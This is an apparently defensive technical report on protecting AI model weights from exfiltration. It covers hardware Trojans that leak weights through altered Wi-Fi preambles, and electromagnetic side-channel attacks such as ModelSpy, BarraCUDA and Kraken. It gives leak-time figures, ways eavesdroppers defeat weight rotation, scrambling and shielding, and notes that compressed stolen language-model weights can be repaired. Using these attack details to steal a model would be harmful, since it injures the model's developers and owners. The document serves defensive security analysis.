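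Rebuilding frames is also much harder than replacing preambles. The second stage would have to receive a full frame, which lasts about 244 microseconds, before it could check and correct the data. An acknowledgement to the device is due about 10 microseconds after the frame ends. The second stage would have to send that acknowledgement itself and communicate separately with the intended receiver, so it would need to be a second complete radio. Replacing the preamble requires only a stored pattern and a signal that marks the start of the frame.

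Either kind of stage has to be trustworthy. An attacker who can add a Trojan could also tamper with a preamble replacer on the same chip, as they could with an on-chip detector. The tampered replacer could then copy the hidden bits from the old preamble into the new one. A small separate chip from another foundry would be safer, and it would be easy to test because its output should always match the standard.

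Many products have the whole radio on one chip, which leaves nowhere to insert another stage. Their owners could turn off the built-in radio and connect the device by cable to a separate Wi-Fi adapter, which would generate all the frames.

### A daily budget of frames

Limiting the number of frames works even against an eavesdropper with perfect reception, unlike reducing the signal strength outside the premises. By the leak-time formula, one copy of MobileNetV3-Large takes 21,932,128 frames. If the owner of a camera wants a copy to take at least a year, the daily budget is

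$$\frac{21{,}932{,}128}{365} \approx 60{,}000 \text{ frames}$$

At 1,500 bytes per frame, the budget is 90 megabytes a day. A camera streaming video at 4 megabits per second sends about 333 frames per second and would use this up in three minutes. The budget works well for a camera that sends a 150-kilobyte picture whenever something moves, because it allows 600 pictures a day.

The same calculation gives very different budgets for other secrets:

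| Secret | Frames for one copy | Daily budget for one copy a year |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 32 | One frame every 11 days |
| LeNet-5, quantized to 8 bits | 61,470 | 168 |
| YOLO11n | 10.5 million | 29,000 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 21.9 million | 60,000 |
| 7 billion weights at 4 bits | 3.5 billion | 9.6 million |

No useful device could stay within the budget for a key, and few could stay within the one for the quantized LeNet-5.

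A budget should count every frame the device transmits, including its acknowledgements of incoming data, since these also begin with a preamble. If the device acknowledges each frame separately, downloading a 100-megabyte software update produces about 67,000 acknowledgements, more than a day's allowance. Newer versions of Wi-Fi can reduce the number of frames by sending many packets behind one preamble. With 40 packets in each frame, the streaming camera would need a month instead of 18 hours to leak MobileNetV3-Large. The router should count the frames, because a compromised device could ignore its own limit.

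The budget also needs a margin, because the attacker may not need every bit of the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a language model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. They then repaired it with further training on about 0.01% as much text as the original model was trained on. The repaired model scored 54.9% on a broad test of knowledge, and the original scored 56.5%. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the compressed weights had kept most of the original model's knowledge. A small Trojan probably couldn't run this compression, but it could leave out the less important digits of each weight. If it sent only a quarter of each 32-bit number, the camera's budget would fall to 15,000 frames a day.

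### Pauses and wired links

Turning the radio off at night reduces the leak only if the device sends fewer frames overall. A camera that stores its video overnight and uploads it in the morning sends just as many. The leak continues when transmission resumes, and each new frame adds to what the eavesdropper already has. Switching off the power might help more. If the Trojan started again from the first weight after every restart, a device restarted daily might never leak the later weights. But an attacker could design the Trojan to avoid this, so a defender shouldn't depend on it.

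Delay is still useful if somebody is looking for the leak. For data centres, Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, so the attacker remains undetected for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With their value of 0.1% a day, a year-long theft has a 31% chance of discovery, while a two-hour theft has almost none. If nobody is checking, *p* is zero and delay only makes the attacker wait longer.

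Replacing the wireless link with a cable removes the radio channel, provided that the radio is off. A software switch works only if the suspect chip carries out the command, so it is safer to buy a version without a radio, or at least to disconnect the antenna and check for transmissions with a separate receiver. A Trojan could try to hide data in the cable traffic instead, but the eavesdropper would then need access to the cable or the network. Cables are a reasonable choice for fixed cameras and factory equipment, though they add installation costs and are impractical for anything that moves or runs on a battery.

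### Replacing the weights before they have all leaked

If a copy takes a year to leak and the developer installs a new model every month, the eavesdropper gets only about 8% of each version. Whether the pieces are useful together depends on how much the model changes between versions. A routine update may alter most weights only slightly, and neural networks can tolerate some errors, so a mixture of versions might work or need only a little repair. Training a new model from a different random starting point would make the pieces much harder to combine, but the developer would have to pay for the training again.

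A cheaper possibility is to change the weights without changing what the model does. Brown and colleagues tried this on language models, following a proposal by Buck Shlegeris. These models contain pairs of weight matrices, here called *M₁* and *M₂*, that affect part of the calculation only through their product. The defender picks a random invertible matrix *O*, multiplies *M₂* by *O* and *M₁* by the inverse of *O*, and the two changes cancel:

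$$(M_1 O^{-1})(O M_2) = M_1 M_2$$

The individual weights are now different, but the product is the same. If the defender repeats this with a new *O* at regular intervals, pieces leaked at different times should no longer fit together.

Brown and colleagues also found a way around their own defence. An attacker with both matrices from the same interval can multiply them, which cancels *O*, and use the product to convert each version to a common form. The researchers needed only tens of training steps to recover useful weights for one layer of a model, although recovering all the layers at once was much harder. Adding noise increased the errors in the attacker's calculation by nearly 50%, but the model's score on the knowledge test fell by 6%. They also expect a skilled attacker could filter out the noise.

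The defence might work better against a hardware Trojan. Brown and colleagues' attacker controls the server and can process the weights before sending them, whereas the weight-stealing Trojan sends them as they are. The eavesdropper would therefore need to receive complete matrices between one change of the weights and the next. A layer with a million 32-bit weights takes over three hours to leak from the streaming camera, so if the weights changed hourly, they would change before the eavesdropper had the whole layer. This is untested, and the defence would need adapting for networks such as MobileNetV3-Large, which don't have these pairs of matrices. A trusted computer would also have to calculate the new weights, because if the suspect chip did so, a Trojan might be able to read *O*.

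Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. That may be less true of small image networks, because an attacker could keep the stolen layers and train replacements for the missing ones. An outdated copy can also be valuable. Barbaza and colleagues mention that an attacker may want a model's weights to design inputs that fool it, and an input that fools last month's version of a security camera's model may well fool the current one.

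## Encrypting transmitted frames

Wi-Fi already encrypts most of the data a device sends. This encryption does not protect the preamble, where the published Trojan hides the weights, but it blocks some much faster leaks. Researchers have also tried scrambling the preamble. Barbaza and colleagues tested neither kind of encryption against their Trojan, so the conclusions here about weight theft are inferences.

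### What Wi-Fi encrypts

*Wi-Fi* (2025), a tutorial, explains that Wi-Fi can encrypt the exchanges between a device and its access point (usually a router) once the device has joined the network. Earlier messages are unencrypted, and some header fields stay readable even after the device joins. The IEEE 802.11 working group (2024), which writes the Wi-Fi standard, lists several of these fields that reveal a device's presence, including its address, the sequence number (which helps the receiver spot repeated frames) and the packet number (which the cipher uses to encrypt each frame differently).

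A new amendment, 802.11bi, hides more of this information. The working group published it on 23 October 2026, according to IEEE 802.11's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks*, so few products are likely to support it yet. The last column of the table is based partly on drafts from 2025, so some details may differ from the published version.

| Part of the transmission | Wi-Fi without 802.11bi | With 802.11bi's privacy features |
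|---|---|---|
| Payload | Encrypted on a protected network | Encrypted |
| Request to join the network, and the reply | Readable | Encrypted |
| Device's radio address | Readable | Readable, but temporary |
| Original source and final destination, if included | Sometimes readable | Encrypted if the device uses this option |
| Sequence number and packet number | Readable | Readable, but shifted by a secret amount |
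| Physical-layer control information | Readable | Readable |
| Preamble | Fixed and public | Fixed and public |

The header changes are optional. In Hawkes, Ho and colleagues (2025), *D1.0 CIDs FA mechanisms summary*, they require multi-link operation, a feature that lets a device use several radio links at once. In a companion draft on the header fields, Hawkes, Ho and colleagues (2025) give the rule for the packet number:

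$$\text{number sent} = (\text{packet number} + \text{secret offset}) \bmod 2^{48}$$

The offset stays the same for a period called an epoch, then changes along with the device's address.

This would be only a small obstacle to weight theft. An eavesdropper can use these numbers to notice missed frames, and the offset doesn't hide the gaps. If the real numbers are 17, 18 and 20 and the offset is 1,000, the device sends 1,017, 1,018 and 1,020, so the eavesdropper can still see that 1,019 is missing. The temporary addresses make it harder to follow a device from one epoch to the next, but the altered preambles could identify it.

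The amendment doesn't protect the preamble. Its official scope is medium access control, the part of Wi-Fi that handles addresses, encryption and whose turn it is to transmit (IEEE 802.11, *IEEE P802.11-Task Group BI (EPP) Meeting Update*). In Huang (2025), *11bi D1.0 editorial comments*, a reviewer points out that the draft modifies none of the standard's physical-layer sections. Huang replies that the draft does encrypt reports about the radio path, which relate to a physical-layer feature. But devices send those reports to each other as data, so encrypting them doesn't change the preamble.

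### One frame through the transmitter

Suppose a camera with the published Trojan sends 1,500 bytes of video. The frame takes shape in four steps:

1. The camera encrypts the video, attaches an integrity code that lets the receiver detect changes to the encrypted data, and adds the header.
2. The physical layer adds error-correcting bits and turns the result into a waveform.
3. The physical layer puts the preamble and control information in front. Here the Trojan replaces the short training field with one of 256 stored versions, one for each possible value of a byte.
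4. The analogue part of the radio sends the frame to the antenna.

The Trojan leaves the encrypted video unchanged, so the integrity check passes and the intended receiver decrypts the video normally. The eavesdropper reads the strengths of the subcarriers in the preamble and can ignore the payload. It therefore needs no key, and a longer Wi-Fi password or a stronger cipher would not stop it.

An experiment on a simpler radio supports this reasoning. The key-leaking Trojan in *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs* also alters the signal after encryption, without violating the transmission protocol.

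### Leaks that encryption does stop

If attackers compromise the camera's software instead of its chip, the software could copy the weights into ordinary packets. MobileNetV3-Large fits into 14,622 frames of 1,500 bytes, which take 4.7 seconds to send at the rate used for the published leak times, compared with nearly two hours through the preamble channel. Anyone within range could record the packets and obtain the model unless the network encrypts them, in which case an eavesdropper without the key gets only ciphertext.

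Wi-Fi encryption ends at the router, so it would not stop compromised software from sending the weights to a server on the internet. The owner would have to prevent that by restricting where the camera can connect. On older networks that use WPA2 with a shared password, somebody who knows the password and records the camera joining can work out the camera's key. WPA3 prevents this. A Trojan could also leak the Wi-Fi key through the preamble, and Abdelazim and colleagues note that an eavesdropper with the key could decrypt the device's communication.

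Encryption can also make a leak harder for the owner to find. A monitor that can read the camera's uploads can search them for pieces of the weight file. Good ciphertext looks like random bits, so without the key the monitor can't distinguish weights from video except by the amount of data and its timing. The owner could inspect the traffic at the router, after Wi-Fi decryption, but many devices separately encrypt their traffic to the manufacturer's server. To read that traffic, the owner needs the manufacturer's cooperation or a device that allows the owner to decrypt it.

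Random-looking header fields raise a similar problem. A device that chooses its own random address could choose one containing 46 stolen bits, and nobody could tell by looking at the address. The 802.11bi drafts avoid this by having both ends calculate the temporary address from a shared secret, so the router can ignore frames with any other address.

The integrity code partly protects against tampering after encryption. If a Trojan overwrites part of the ciphertext with stolen data, the check fails and the receiver discards the frame. But the receiver corrects transmission errors before it checks the code, so a Trojan that changes no more bits than the error correction can repair would go unnoticed.

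### Scrambling the preamble

Physical-layer encryption scrambles the waveform, or the bits that describe it, instead of the contents of a packet. Abdelazim and colleagues list it among the ways to prevent covert channels but don't test it. They cite Chacko, Juretus and colleagues (2017), *Physical Gate Based Preamble Obfuscation for Securing Wireless Communication*, which describes a transmitter and receiver that share a secret preamble to stop outsiders from decoding frames or jamming them as soon as they begin. Chacko and colleagues did not test this scheme against a Trojan in the transmitter.

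The transmitter XORs the preamble with a secret key just before the frame enters the transmit buffer, and leaves the payload unchanged. The receiver reverses the XOR before it looks for the start of the frame. An all-zero key does not alter the standard preamble, so two devices that fail to agree on a key can still communicate.

A receiver usually finds a frame in two stages. First it compares the signal with a delayed copy of itself, because the short training field repeats every 16 samples. Then it compares the signal with a stored copy of the preamble to find the exact timing. If *r*(*n*) is the received signal at sample *n* and *s*(*m*) is the stored preamble, the receiver looks for high values of

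$$A(n) = \left|\sum_m r(n+m)\, r^*(n+m+16)\right|$$

and then of

$$B(n) = \left|\sum_m r(n+m)\, s^*(m)\right|$$

where the asterisk means the complex conjugate, which makes matching samples add up. The first formula doesn't contain *s*. Chacko and colleagues keep the repetition, so anybody can carry out the first stage. The second stage fails without the key, and so does channel estimation.

They concede that an attacker with unlimited time and memory could record everything and synchronise later, but consider this unrealistic. That assumption is reasonable for jamming, which has to happen while the frame is in the air, but a weight thief can process the recording later. The short training field has 160 samples at Wi-Fi's basic sampling rate, or 640 bytes at four bytes per sample, so recording this field for one copy of MobileNetV3-Large takes about 14 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card.

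In the first experiment, software created frames with scrambled preambles, and real radio hardware transmitted them. Ordinary decoding software could not recover the payload. In the second, Chacko and colleagues built the scrambler into a radio on a programmable chip and sent frames through an emulated channel. Without scrambling, the exact-timing stage produced two clear peaks. The peaks disappeared when the frames were scrambled and returned when the receiver was given the key.

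They did not measure bit error rates, so the effect on a weak connection is unknown. Every key they tried worked, but they left it to later work to find out how to choose keys that keep the preamble usable despite noise and fading.

The hardware overhead of scrambling the preamble is probably small. Chacko and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which adding an XOR gate to an existing gate raised its delay by about 140%, its power by 85% and its area by 125%. A single gate with the key built in had 23% less delay, 29% lower power use and 19.8% less area than the XOR version. These percentages apply to individual gates, and a preamble scrambler needs relatively few. SyncLock, which scrambles and restores the preamble inside the chip, added only about 1.1% to the radio's digital circuitry. Chacko and colleagues give no total for their own scrambler, but report that its extra delay didn't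 disturb the rest of the radio.

The two devices can share a key by any standard method. Chacko and colleagues derive it from the radio path, which distorts a signal in nearly the same way in both directions. Each device measures the distortion and calculates the same key without sending it. An eavesdropper elsewhere in the room measures a different path. But a Trojan inside one of the devices may be able to read the key from memory.

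### Before, inside and after the scrambler

Whether a secret preamble protects the weights depends mainly on where the Trojan makes its changes. The table gives the likely results, which nobody has tested.

| Position of the Trojan | What the device transmits | Likely effect on the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scrambler | An altered preamble, then scrambled | Stops it if the key is new for every frame |
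| Inside the scrambler | Whatever the Trojan produces | Little or none |
| After the scrambler | A secret preamble, then altered | Slows it at most, if the eavesdropper has a reference |

The published Trojan is in the preamble generator, before Chacko and colleagues' scrambler. If the key is random and new for every frame, any stolen byte could have produced any scrambled preamble, so the eavesdropper learns nothing about the byte from the preamble.

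Reusing the key across frames gives much less protection. For example, if the normal preamble is 1011, the Trojan's version is 1010 and the key is 0110, the device transmits them as 1101 and 1100. XORing these cancels the key and gives 0001, the difference between the original preambles. The eavesdropper knows the 256 versions that the Trojan can produce, so after enough frames it could work out which version each one contains.

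The scrambler also has to change the strengths of the subcarriers. If it only flipped their signs, an eavesdropper could still read the hidden bits. The eavesdropper wouldn't need exact timing, because a repeating signal has the same subcarrier strengths wherever in the repetition the measurement begins.

A Trojan inside the scrambler can read the key and choose its changes to suit it. It could also force the key to zero. The two devices might treat this as a failure to agree on a key and go back to the standard preamble. The published attack would then work. To prevent this fallback, the devices would have to refuse to communicate without a secret preamble.

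A Trojan after the scrambler can't use the published table of finished waveforms, because the receiver expects a secret preamble that isn't in the table. It has to alter whatever waveform passes through. Let *S* be the secret strength of one subcarrier, *H* the effect of the path through the air, *b* the hidden bit and *a* the Trojan's reduction, here 0.15. Ignoring noise, the strength that reaches the eavesdropper is

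$$Y = (1 - ab)\,H S$$

The eavesdropper doesn't know *H* or *S*, but may not need them separately. If the secret preamble stays the same for many frames and neither device moves, *Y* takes only two values. If a subcarrier sometimes arrives at 0.60 and sometimes at 0.51, the ratio between the levels is 0.85, so the lower level must mean a 1. The eavesdropper has in effect estimated the part of the secret preamble needed to read the bits.

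A new key for every frame prevents this comparison between frames, but there may still be a reference within the frame. The first stage of synchronisation relies on repetitions of the same secret pattern. If the Trojan alters some repetitions and leaves others alone, the eavesdropper can divide one by the other:

$$\frac{Y_{\text{altered}}}{Y_{\text{unaltered}}} = \frac{(1 - ab)\,HS}{HS} = 1 - ab$$

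The result is 0.85 or 1, whatever the secret is. The repetition that helps the intended receiver find the frame therefore also gives the eavesdropper a reference. Each measurement uses only part of the field, so noise would make the reading less reliable. The change might also disturb the intended receiver.

The payload could also serve as a reference. A Trojan could lower the strength of the whole preamble, and the eavesdropper could compare it with the payload, provided the scrambler keeps the preamble's average power steady. This would leak one bit per frame instead of eight, so leaking MobileNetV3-Large would take about 16 hours at full speed.

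Without any reference, the eavesdropper would have to average many copies, as with dithering that varies each subcarrier separately.

Scrambling the whole frame would also protect against Trojans that hide data in the payload's signal points or error-correcting bits, provided the Trojans act before the scrambler. It would not stop a Trojan in the analogue circuitry, which comes after the scrambler, or one that hides data in the timing of packets.

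### What a secret preamble costs

Ordinary Wi-Fi encryption costs almost nothing extra because Wi-Fi chips already include it. A secret preamble is much harder to introduce, partly because neighbouring devices also listen for preambles to avoid transmitting at the same time. In a standard 20 MHz channel, a Wi-Fi device must wait if it receives a recognisable preamble at −82 dBm (a measure of signal power). The threshold for an unrecognised signal is −62 dBm, which is 100 times as strong. Neighbouring devices would therefore sometimes transmit over a frame with a secret preamble, and data would be lost.

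Older devices couldn't receive frames with a secret preamble. The next generation of Wi-Fi has to remain compatible with older devices and share the same bands with them, according to IEEE 802.11's *IEEE P802.11-Task Group BN (UHR) Meeting Update*. A secret preamble is therefore unlikely to become part of standard Wi-Fi soon. Devices would also still need the public preamble to find a network and agree on a key, and a Trojan could leak data in the frames that use it.

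Routers would need major changes, because a router has to recognise the preamble before it can read the sender's address, so it can't use the address to look up the right key. If it serves 20 devices and each key lasts for one frame, it has to listen for 20 preambles at once. If it also allows for up to three missed frames from each device, the number rises to 80. In the 802.11bi drafts, receivers handle changing addresses by accepting both the old and the new one around the start of each epoch. The same approach wouldn't work well for preamble keys, because a key that lasted a whole epoch would give the eavesdropper many frames to compare.

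Generating the keys should be quick. The repeating pattern in SyncLock's radio has 512 bits, so a key of that length needs four 128-bit blocks from AES. The AES engine that Xuan, Fu and colleagues used for memory encryption takes 11 clock cycles per block, so it would generate the key in 44 cycles, or less than half a microsecond at 100 MHz. The device could also prepare the key before it has anything to send.

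The buyer of a finished device can't add a scrambler to its radio chip. A company that designs both ends of a link, such as factory sensors and their base station, could. But it would need to put the scrambler on a separate, trusted chip so that a Trojan in the radio chip couldn't read the key or act after the scrambler. The company could more easily use that trusted chip to replace the suspect preamble with a clean one, which would work with every existing receiver.

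## Shielding and control of radio emissions

Encrypting frames makes the signal hard to interpret but leaves it strong. A device's owner can also weaken the signal reaching an eavesdropper by putting metal around the device, lowering its transmit power or aiming its antenna. These measures try to reduce the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) below what the theft requires. Barbaza and colleagues measured how errors depend on SNR but tested no shields or special antennas, so the estimates here combine their measurements with standard radio calculations.

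How far an owner can go depends on where the emission comes from:

| Source of the emission | Example | Effect of a complete shield |
|---|---|---|
| Data hidden in legitimate transmissions | A camera whose Trojan alters its Wi-Fi preambles | Stops the leak, but also the camera's connection |
| An unauthorised radio | A transmitter hidden in a server | Stops the leak without harming the server |
| Unintended emissions from computation | The field around a working GPU | Stops the leak without harming the GPU |

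### How a shield works and where it leaks

Shielding effectiveness compares the strength of the field at one spot without the shield, *E₀*, and with it, *E₁*:

$$\text{SE} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{E_0}{E_1}\right)$$

A shield of 20 dB makes the field 10 times weaker, and one of 100 dB makes it 100,000 times weaker.

Metal reflects most of a radio wave because the wave drives currents in the surface that send it back. The part that enters the metal loses energy as heat, weakening by 8.7 dB for every 0.0017 mm of aluminium at 2.4 GHz. Kitchen foil about 0.016 mm thick therefore absorbs about 83 dB, and reflection adds about 70 dB. Foil would be more than enough if it could enclose a device without a gap.

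In practice the gaps decide how good a shield is. A narrow slot of length *L* limits the shielding to roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\lambda}{2L}\right)$$

where *λ* is the wavelength, 12.5 cm at 2.4 GHz. A slot 1 cm long leaves only 16 dB, and one of 6 cm leaves almost nothing, even if it is as thin as a sheet of paper. Shielded doors therefore have springy metal gaskets that make contact all the way round.

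Shielded rooms need airflow, so their vents are made of many narrow metal tubes, arranged like a honeycomb. Radio waves that are too long to fit across a tube weaken as they travel along it, by about 27 dB for each distance equal to the tube's width. A tube 3 mm wide and 12 mm long could in theory weaken Wi-Fi signals by almost 110 dB.

A wire that passes through the wall picks up the field inside and radiates it again outside, even if the hole it runs through would block the wave without the wire. *Preserving Information Security at Data Centres* (Currie, 2023), written by a director of a company that makes filters, correctly notes that information can escape along power, telephone and control lines. A power filter at the wall passes the low-frequency mains current and diverts high frequencies into the shield. Filtering a fast data cable is harder because the data use high frequencies too,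 so optical fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity, is usually a better choice.

### How many copies a weaker signal costs the attacker

If a shield removes 10 dB, an eavesdropper that had an SNR of 30 dB now has 20 dB. In free space, the effect is the same as moving the eavesdropper about 3.2 times further away, for example from 10 metres to 32, since

$$10^{10/20} \approx 3.2$$

With that loss, the laboratory attack needed a majority vote over nine copies instead of a single copy, so the shield lengthens the theft of MobileNetV3-Large from two hours to about 18. That delay would matter little to an attacker who can leave a receiver running overnight.

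If the owner weakens the signal until 10% of the bits arrive wrong, the majority-vote formula gives an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ with 29 copies and 7 × 10⁻⁹ with 31, which is low enough for every model in the tests. Sending 31 copies of MobileNetV3-Large takes two and a half days at full speed, or 24 days from a camera streaming at 4 megabits per second. The quantized LeNet-5 tolerates more errors and would need only nine copies, which take three minutes to send.

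An eavesdropper could counter dithering by averaging the measured amplitudes, which takes fewer copies than voting. The table gives estimates of how many copies must be averaged to reduce the error rate for MobileNetV3-Large to 10⁻⁸. The error rates at 30 and 20 dB come from Barbaza and colleagues' measurements. The others are extrapolated from the 20 dB figure, assuming normally distributed noise.

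| Signal lost | Eavesdropper's SNR | Wrong bits in one copy | Copies to average | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 dB | Under 0.000001% | 1 | 2 hours |
| 10 dB | 20 dB | 0.07% | 4 | 8 hours |
| 18 dB | 12 dB | 10% | 20 | 39 hours |
| 30 dB | 0 dB | 37% | 310 | 25 days |
| 40 dB | −10 dB | 46% | 3,100 | 8 months |
| 50 dB | −20 dB | 49% | 31,000 | 7 years |

Every extra 10 dB of shielding multiplies the eavesdropper's work by ten, so modest shielding delays the theft by hours and good shielding delays it by years. The actual delays are probably longer, especially at signal-to-noise ratios below about 0 dB, where the eavesdropper would struggle even to find the frames. However, the eavesdropper can recover some of the lost signal by using a better antenna or moving closer.

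### Turning the power down and aiming the antenna

Lowering the transmit power by 10 dB, say from 100 milliwatts to 10, weakens the signal by 10 dB at every receiver, including the intended one. This helps when the intended receiver is much closer than the eavesdropper. If a router is 3 metres from the camera and the eavesdropper is 30 metres away, the eavesdropper's signal is 20 dB weaker in free space. The owner could turn the power down until the router receives the camera at 25 dB, which is still ample. An eavesdropper with a similar receiver would receive it at 5 dB and would need about 100 copies, or eight days of transmission at full speed.

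An eavesdropper could undo that advantage with a directional antenna: 15 dB of gain would bring them back to 20 dB. A Trojan in the radio chip could also ignore the power setting. A fixed attenuator, a small part between the radio and the antenna that turns some of the signal into heat, would be harder to bypass, but it also weakens incoming signals. It doesn't reduce radiation from the circuit board itself, so the device may also need a metal case.

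If the owner lowers the transmit power enough to weaken the connection, the device will switch to a slower data rate. At 6 megabits per second, a full frame takes about 2 milliseconds to send, and the fastest possible leak of MobileNetV3-Large takes nearly 13 hours instead of two. If the device sends a fixed number of frames each day, the leak takes just as long at the slower rate. Each frame also occupies the channel for longer and uses more battery.

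A directional antenna on the device sends more of the signal towards the router and less elsewhere. If the antenna is 8 dB stronger than an ordinary one towards the router and 10 dB weaker to the sides, the owner can lower the transmit power by 8 dB without weakening the connection. An eavesdropper off to the side then receives a signal 18 dB weaker, enough for a 10% error rate in the estimate above. But the beam continues past the router, so an eavesdropper behind the router could receive the camera's signal almost as well as before. Indoors, walls also reflect some of the beam in other directions.

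### A room that contains both ends of the link

A complete shield can still allow Wi-Fi if it surrounds both the device and the router. The router decodes each frame inside the room and sends only the payload out, through an optical fibre. This stops data hidden in the preamble or any other feature of the waveform from leaving the room, but not data hidden in the payload itself.

An attacker could still get a receiver into the shielded room to record the frames, such as a visitor's phone or another product from the same dishonest manufacturer. The signal also escapes while the door is open. An occasional opening would leak little of a whole model but could be enough to leak a key.

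Shielded rooms suit test laboratories, server rooms and perhaps some factory lines, but they can't protect a security camera in a shop or a sensor on a vehicle.

### Radios that nobody authorised

An attacker who wants a model too large for the preamble channel could hide a separate transmitter in a server and make the weights the whole message. Shannon's capacity formula gives the highest rate at which any transmitter can send data without errors:

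$$C = B \log_2(1 + S/N)$$

Here *B* is the bandwidth and *S/N* is the SNR as a plain ratio. The table assumes a 20 MHz channel and an eavesdropper who would have an SNR of 30 dB without a shield.

| Shielding | Highest data rate | 256-bit key | MobileNetV3-Large | 1 trillion weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 199 megabits per second | 1 microsecond | 1 second | 11 hours |
| 50 dB | 287 kilobits per second | 1 millisecond | 10 minutes | 11 months |
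| 100 dB | 3 bits per second | 1.5 minutes | 2 years | 88,000 years |

A real transmitter would be slower than this. The calculation still shows that 50 dB is poor protection against a dedicated transmitter, although it would make the preamble channel almost useless, and that even 100 dB doesn't protect a key for long.

Shielding therefore works best together with a search for the transmitter. Bastille (2026), which sells radio monitoring, describes systems for AI data centres that receive signals without transmitting and can compare what they detect with records of who entered the building. The monitor should be inside the shield, where the signal is strongest. It can flag an unknown transmitter in a room that should have none, but flagging an approved device whose frames are slightly wrong is harder.

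### ModelSpy and the shape of a network

A chip without a radio or a Trojan also radiates. A GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit a faint signal, and its strength rises and falls with the work the GPU is doing. Each kind of network layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern. The signal can be written as

$$s_{\text{EM}}(t) = s_{\text{carrier}}(t) \cdot s_{\text{DNN}}(t)$$

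where the first factor is the constant emission and the second is the pattern of activity from the network.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used this effect for an attack called ModelSpy. They recorded radio emissions from five NVIDIA gaming GPUs (the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti) with a programmable radio small enough to hide in a backpack. The radio received signals at 5 GHz, just below the nearby Wi-Fi channels.

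The researchers first trained a neural network to recognise layers from records of memory activity, which are easy to collect, using 2,300 network designs. They then adjusted it with radio recordings of another 260 designs and tested it on 260 designs not used in training. It identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of the moments in the recordings and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right, such as filter sizes.

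The 97.6% is a share of time, so it is not quite the share of layers that ModelSpy identified correctly. When the researchers compared whole sequences of layers, the recovered sequences needed about 14 corrections per 100 layers on average. The recovered designs were still useful. Four image classifiers rebuilt from them and trained on the same data as the originals came within about one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

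Ordinary walls hardly affected the attack. On the RTX 3060 Ti, the accuracy for layers was 97.1% with a clear view and about 96% through wood, glass or concrete. Distance reduced accuracy more, to around 87% at 5 metres and 42.3% at 7 metres. Xiao and colleagues put the working range at 6 metres, though in a preliminary test the attack worked from more than 10 metres with a dish antenna.

The sharp drop between 5 and 7 metres suggests that fairly modest shielding would help, because in free space that extra distance weakens the signal by only 3 dB. Twenty decibels of shielding would cut a 6-metre range to about 60 cm, though nobody has tested this and a bigger antenna would recover some of it.

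ModelSpy recovers a network's architecture but not its weights. This still matters for weight theft because an attacker who uses the Trojan also needs the architecture. Keeping the architecture secret is a weaker defence if someone outside the room can recover it from radio emissions. So far, though, ModelSpy has worked on gaming GPUs, which draw far more power than the chips in small wireless devices.

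For those smaller chips, the closest result is an attack on Google's Edge TPU. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes how the attackers put a probe on top of the chip and compared the signal from the first layer with 5,000 recordings made on an identical chip. They used the best match to choose the 5,000 recordings to try for the second layer, and repeated this for each later layer. They recovered the layer details with 99.91% accuracy. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay point out in *AI Attacks AI* that this attack didn't target weights either, and that each layer took about three hours. At that speed, a network with 50 layers would take about six days. The attacker needs to have the device, so shielding a room would not prevent the attack.

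### Recovering weights from emissions

Some researchers have recovered weights from unintended emissions using correlation analysis. The attacker gives the network an input, guesses a weight, and calculates the intermediate result that the guess would produce. From that result, the attacker predicts how many bits in a register will flip, since each flip uses a little energy. After repeating this for many inputs, the attacker keeps the guess whose predictions best match the measured emissions, then moves on to the next weight.

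Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, recovered model weights from the radio emissions of two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and cameras. They had to know the model's architecture, open the device and place a probe near the GPU. Recording took ten days on the Jetson Nano (around 15 million measurements, according to Mohammadi and colleagues) and one day on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. Each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate. At six minutes each, the 5.48 million weights of MobileNetV3-Large would take about 63 years on one machine, or three weeks on 1,000 machines. NVIDIA advised preventing physical access.

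Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in the follow-up *Kraken*, modelled the energy use of 32 parallel threads together instead of one at a time. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on the Jetson Orin Nano, with roughly 100,000 to 300,000 measurements instead of millions. They also tried an RTX 4090 running a billion-weight language model, from a metre away and through glass. After two million measurements, they could narrow down a weight's value, but only by assuming that they already knew the seven weights next to it. They describe this attack as not yet practical.

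The long-range attack could still matter because many companies fine-tune an open model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights, and an attacker would need to steal only those. Kraken expects metal shielding to stop the attack at a distance. Against a probe inside the case, it suggests other protections, such as shuffling the order of the calculations or masking.

Whole models are much harder to recover than first layers. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker needed fewer than ten measurements to recover an AES key, but 5,000 to recover a working approximation of an eight-layer network and 20,000 for an 11-layer network. For ResNet-18, a common image classifier, 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million.

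Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons why a network's exact weights are hard to recover. The network discards information as it processes data, so the values in its deeper layers vary less and give the attacker less to compare. Floating-point arithmetic also rounds its results, so several different weights can produce exactly the same sum. It is easier to obtain a model that only works about as well as the original, but Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from a device.

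The Trojan avoids all of these difficulties because it copies the stored bits. At present, then, the main reason to shield against unintended emissions is to protect a model's architecture. Protecting weights from a probe depends more on keeping attackers away from the hardware.

### Emission standards and added noise

Governments have tried to control unintended emissions for decades. IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* explains that TEMPEST began as a classified US codename and now refers both to intercepting such emissions and to the standards for suppressing them. NATO's standard, SDIP-27, has three levels, which assume an attacker about 1, 20 or 100 metres away. The exact limits are classified. ModelSpy has a range of 6 metres, so equipment built for the 20-metre level would not necessarily stop it.

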